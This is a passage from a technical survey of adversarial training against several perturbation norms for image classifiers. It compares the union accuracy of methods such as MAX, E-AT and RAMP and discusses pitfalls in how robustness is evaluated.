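The average would give the wrong ranking for anyone who cares about union accuracy. SAT has the joint highest average and MAX one of the lowest among the multi-norm methods, yet MAX is 3.6 points ahead in union accuracy. MAX has lower l1 accuracy than SAT but higher l-infinity accuracy, and l-infinity is where both are weakest. Its clean accuracy is also 3.5 points lower than SAT's. Compared with training in l-infinity alone, AVG does not reduce clean accuracy, while the methods that target the worst case reduce it by about three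 points.

They also take longer. In a related experiment on the same architecture, an epoch took 151 seconds with l-infinity attacks alone, 306 with MSD and 466 with MAX. SAT and E-AT took about 160 seconds.

### Fine-tuning with the two extreme norms

E-AT (extreme norm adversarial training) leaves out l2 attacks. A linear classifier that is robust at the usual l1 and l-infinity radii is also robust up to about 0.61 in l2, and Croce and Hein conjectured that this roughly holds for neural networks too. They tested it by fine-tuning one network with several pairs of radii, from 16/255 in l-infinity and 6 in l1 to 4/255 and 24. The l2 radius guaranteed for linear classifiers is nearly the same for every pair, while the radius guaranteed for any classifier ranges from 0.13 to 0.44. The l2 robustness curves were similar across pairs, as expected if the linear guarantee roughly holds for networks.

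E-AT uses one attack per batch and picks each norm in proportion to the network's recent training error under that norm. If the network fails on 60% of l1-perturbed images and 40% of l-infinity-perturbed ones, 60% of the next batches use l1.

The method can quickly make an existing network more robust to several threat models at once. Three epochs of training, which took about eight minutes, raised the union accuracy of an l-infinity-trained ResNet-18 from 7.7% to 42.2%, about the same as full training. Clean accuracy fell by one point and l-infinity accuracy by 3.8 points. For a much larger network by Gowal and colleagues, union accuracy rose from 8.1% to 51.2%, while l-infinity accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3%.

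On ImageNet, a single epoch of training raised the robust accuracy of a small transformer by Debenedetti from 2.7% to 26.7% in the union of l-infinity at 4/255, l2 at 2 and l1 at 255. Its clean accuracy dropped from 72.8% to 68.0%.

### RAMP and newer results

Fine-tuning on a new norm can quickly destroy robustness in the old one. When Croce and Hein fine-tuned Gowal's large network on l1 attacks alone, three epochs raised its l1 accuracy from 8.1% to 70.2% but cut its l-infinity accuracy from 65.6% to 33.9%. Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, designed a loss to limit this:

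1. Run APGD on each batch in both l-infinity and l1.
2. Find the images that the network still classifies correctly under the l-infinity attack.
3. For those images, penalise the difference between the predicted probabilities on the two perturbed versions. This pulls the l1 predictions towards the l-infinity ones.
4. Add the cross-entropy loss on whichever version of each image has the higher loss.

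When training from scratch, RAMP also trains a copy of the network on clean images in each epoch. It compares the two weight updates layer by layer and mixes in the clean update where they point in similar directions.

With training from scratch, RAMP's 44.6% is only 0.6 points above MAX's 44.0%, and each figure varies by about that much between runs. RAMP's other setting is better evidence for the method because it matches MAX's 44.0% with 1.7 points more clean accuracy.

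Fine-tuning Gowal's large network with RAMP gave 53.3% union accuracy, the highest in any of these papers at the usual CIFAR-10 radii, and 90.6% clean accuracy. Jiang and Singh measured 51.6% union accuracy for E-AT on the same network. On ImageNet, they report 20.9% with RAMP and 17.8% with E-AT for a ResNet-50 by Engstrom and colleagues, but Croce and Hein had reported 21.7% with E-AT from the same starting network. Most of the discrepancy is in l1, where the two figures for E-AT are 18.8% and 24.0%. Jiang and Singh used all of AutoAttack and every test image, while Croce and Hein used only AutoAttack's two APGD attacks, so these results don't show which method is better on ImageNet.

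Jiang and Singh's rule for choosing the two norms also looks wrong. They say they take the two balls with the largest volumes, which they identify as l-infinity and l1. In 3,072 dimensions, cubes with the same volumes as the three balls would have sides of 0.063 for l-infinity, 0.037 for l2 and 0.021 for l1, so the rule would pick l-infinity and l2. Their choice is still sensible, because l-infinity and l1 are the norms in which these networks score lowest.

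*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) takes several experts from a curve of weights that connects trained networks, and routes each input among them. Its union accuracy was 18.23% on CIFAR-100 and 39.65% on ImageNet-100, compared with 15.21% and 35.84% for MSD. Its clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 was 73.58%. It also scored higher than MSD on each norm separately, so its lead is not just the result of a different trade-off between norms. However, routing that changes abruptly with the input can mask gradients, so a black-box attack is a sensible check on such networks.

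### How a multi-norm score can mislead

A weak attack in one norm inflates both that norm's score and, often, the union. Most of the past errors were in l1. Croce and Hein retested earlier defences at radius 12 with the l1 version of AutoAttack:

| Network | Reported l1 accuracy | l1 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Madaan | 55.0% | 51.9% |
| Maini, AVG | 54.0% | 46.8% |
| Maini, MSD | 53.0% | 46.5% |
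| Xu and Yang | 59.63% | 7.6% |
| Kim, retrained | 81.18% | 15.1% |

Union accuracy is less sensitive to such errors, because an l-infinity attack may break the images that the l1 attack misses. The MSD network's l1 score fell by 6.5 points, but its reported union accuracy of 47.0% has to fall by only half a point to match the new l1 score, which it cannot exceed. It may fall further, since some images that withstand the l1 attack will fail under the l-infinity attack.

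The same iteration budget can give a tighter bound in one norm than in another. In l1, the ensembles of Scionis and colleagues matched or beat AutoAttack on 8 of 13 networks with 4,000 queries per image and on all 13 with 12,000. In l2, they did so on 12 networks with 4,000. A small budget shared by all norms therefore probably overestimates robustness more in l1 than in l2. Croce and Hein's ImageNet training used 15 APGD steps in l1 and five in l-infinity, because l1 attacks need more iterations. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) likewise gives each norm its own number of APGD steps. The way a budget is split can also differ by norm, as in the l1 version of AutoAttack, which divides its 1,000 APGD steps into five runs for each loss instead of one run for one loss and nine for the other.

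On MNIST, training in one norm can mask gradients in another. The background pixels are black, with a value of 0, and a network trained at an l-infinity radius of 0.3 learns first-layer filters that zero out any value below about 0.3. An l-infinity attack within that radius cannot push a black pixel past the threshold. An l1 or l2 attack could, but the gradient at a black pixel is zero, so a gradient-based attack gets no signal to change it. Tramèr and Boneh found the same filters in networks trained on all three norms, and gradient-free attacks cut those networks' accuracy to about half.

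Maini and colleagues saw this across their search over training settings. Nearly all their MNIST networks kept more than 50% accuracy under gradient attacks in the three norms. After they added one gradient-free l1 attack, only 10% of the MAX networks stayed above 40%, while about 40% of the MSD networks stayed above 50%.

The radii can turn the union into a single-norm test. Jiang and Singh changed one radius at a time and trained from scratch:

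| Radii (l1, l2, l-infinity) | Method | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 0.5, 2/255 | MAX | 72.1% | 63.6% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| 12, 0.5, 2/255 | RAMP | 73.3% | 64.9% | 59.1% | 59.1% |
| 12, 1.5, 8/255 | E-AT | 41.0% | 25.5% | 52.9% | 25.5% |
| 12, 1.5, 8/255 | RAMP | 43.4% | 37.2% | 51.1% | 37.1% |

Union accuracy equals the l1 score in the upper two rows and is within 0.1 points of the l2 score in the lower two. When union accuracy matches the lowest single-norm score, attacks in the other norms fooled the model on almost no additional inputs. The lower two rows are a poor test of E-AT because E-AT's argument for skipping l2 attacks applies only to l2 radii up to 0.61.

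A "worst-case" drop is also hard to interpret without knowing the radii and models used. *Auto-ART* reports that ten RobustBench models scored 23.5 points lower in the worst case over norms than under l-infinity attacks. The l-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 networks tested by Scionis and colleagues lost far more than that under l1 attacks alone, so the 23.5-point figure probably reflects milder radii or a different mix of models.

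### Rotations, and attacks that mix threat models

Many changes that keep an image's true label are large in every norm. For example, shifting a photograph by one pixel can change thousands of pixel values. Tramèr and Boneh tried every combination from a grid of rotations up to 30 degrees and shifts up to 3 pixels. Their l-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 71.0% accuracy under l-infinity attack. Under rotations and shifts it kept only about 9%, judging from the average they report, compared with 5.9% for an undefended network. Training against l-infinity attacks therefore added little robustness to rotations and shifts, and a network trained on rotations scored 0% under l-infinity attack. Training on both attack types with MAX gave a union accuracy of 65.7%.

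Even union accuracy assumes that the attacker uses one threat model per image. Tramèr and Boneh also tested mixtures, such as half the allowed rotation followed by noise at half the l-infinity radius:

| Dataset and threat models | Union accuracy | Accuracy under mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity and l1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity and rotation | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| MNIST, l-infinity and rotation | 83.8% | 62.6% |

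For a linear classifier, an attack that mixes two norms is no stronger than the better of the two full attacks, because it lowers the score by a weighted average of what they achieve. Tramèr and Boneh see the CIFAR-10 result for l-infinity and l1 as consistent with this, although the 3.1-point difference is still 31 more misclassified images out of 1,000. The argument does not apply to rotation, which does not simply add to the pixel values, and mixtures that include rotation are much stronger.

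### Attacks unseen in training

Croce and Hein tested networks on eight attacks that none of them had trained on. Three are sparse attacks, which change a few pixels (l0), a small patch, or a frame around the image. The other five come from Kang and colleagues, who turned fog, snow, striped Gabor noise, elastic warping, and changes to the image's JPEG encoding into attacks by optimising the details of each distortion. The table shows five of the eight attacks, with the average and union over all eight. PAT, by Laidlaw and colleagues, trains against a perceptual distance, which compares two images by a network's internal features instead of their pixels.

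| Training | Fog | Elastic | Patch | JPEG | l0 | Average of 8 | Union of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.3% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| l-infinity | 36.0% | 59.4% | 21.6% | 5.1% | 7.3% | 30.5% | 2.0% |
| l2 | 44.9% | 56.6% | 25.0% | 14.0% | 13.2% | 29.6% | 4.5% |
| l1 | 35.6% | 53.3% | 41.3% | 25.5% | 40.9% | 34.9% | 8.6% |
| PAT | 53.5% | 53.5% | 37.9% | 13.7% | 23.3% | 33.9% | 8.0% |
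| MAX | 34.5% | 58.5% | 34.6% | 33.5% | 35.1% | 39.7% | 15.3% |
| E-AT | 34.8% | 58.6% | 37.7% | 38.7% | 39.5% | 40.4% | 15.9% |

Training against l-infinity attacks greatly improves robustness to elastic warping, barely improves it against JPEG and l0 attacks, and reduces it against fog. The multi-norm networks are seldom the best on a single attack, but they do very badly on fewer attacks, which is why their union accuracy is almost twice that of the best other network. PAT is designed for this kind of generalisation, yet E-AT did better. The PAT network has a different architecture, so the training method may not fully explain the difference.

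These results also give a rough estimate of how well each norm score predicts robustness to unseen attacks. The test includes, on a larger architecture, the eight methods that Croce and Hein trained from scratch and compared on the ResNet-18. Across these eight, the rank correlation with union accuracy on the unseen attacks is 0.14 for the l-infinity score, 0.19 for l2, 0.43 for l1 and 0.88 for union accuracy over the three norms. Eight methods on two architectures are weak evidence, and the last correlation is high partly because all five multi-norm methods beat all three single-norm ones. Still, the l-infinity score is a poor predictor here, since the method that ranks first on it ranks last on the unseen attacks.

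However, the ranking of networks trained against a single norm depends on the test. Jiang and Singh used six unseen attacks on networks of the same larger architecture and found the opposite order, with a union accuracy of 19.1% for l-infinity training, 16.2% for l2 and 12.8% for l1. Their attacks include no patches or frames, and the l-infinity network kept 55.5% accuracy under their l0 attack, compared with 7.3% under Croce and Hein's. The multi-norm methods had the highest union accuracy in both tests. In Jiang and Singh's test, E-AT reached 21.9%, MAX 24.4% and RAMP 26.1%.

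Resistance to ordinary image corruption does not carry over to attacks of this kind. Jiang and Singh included in their comparison a network by Diffenderfer and colleagues designed to handle noise, blur and similar defects. It classified 91.1% of images with such defects correctly, compared with 75.5% for RAMP, but its union accuracy on the six attacks was zero.
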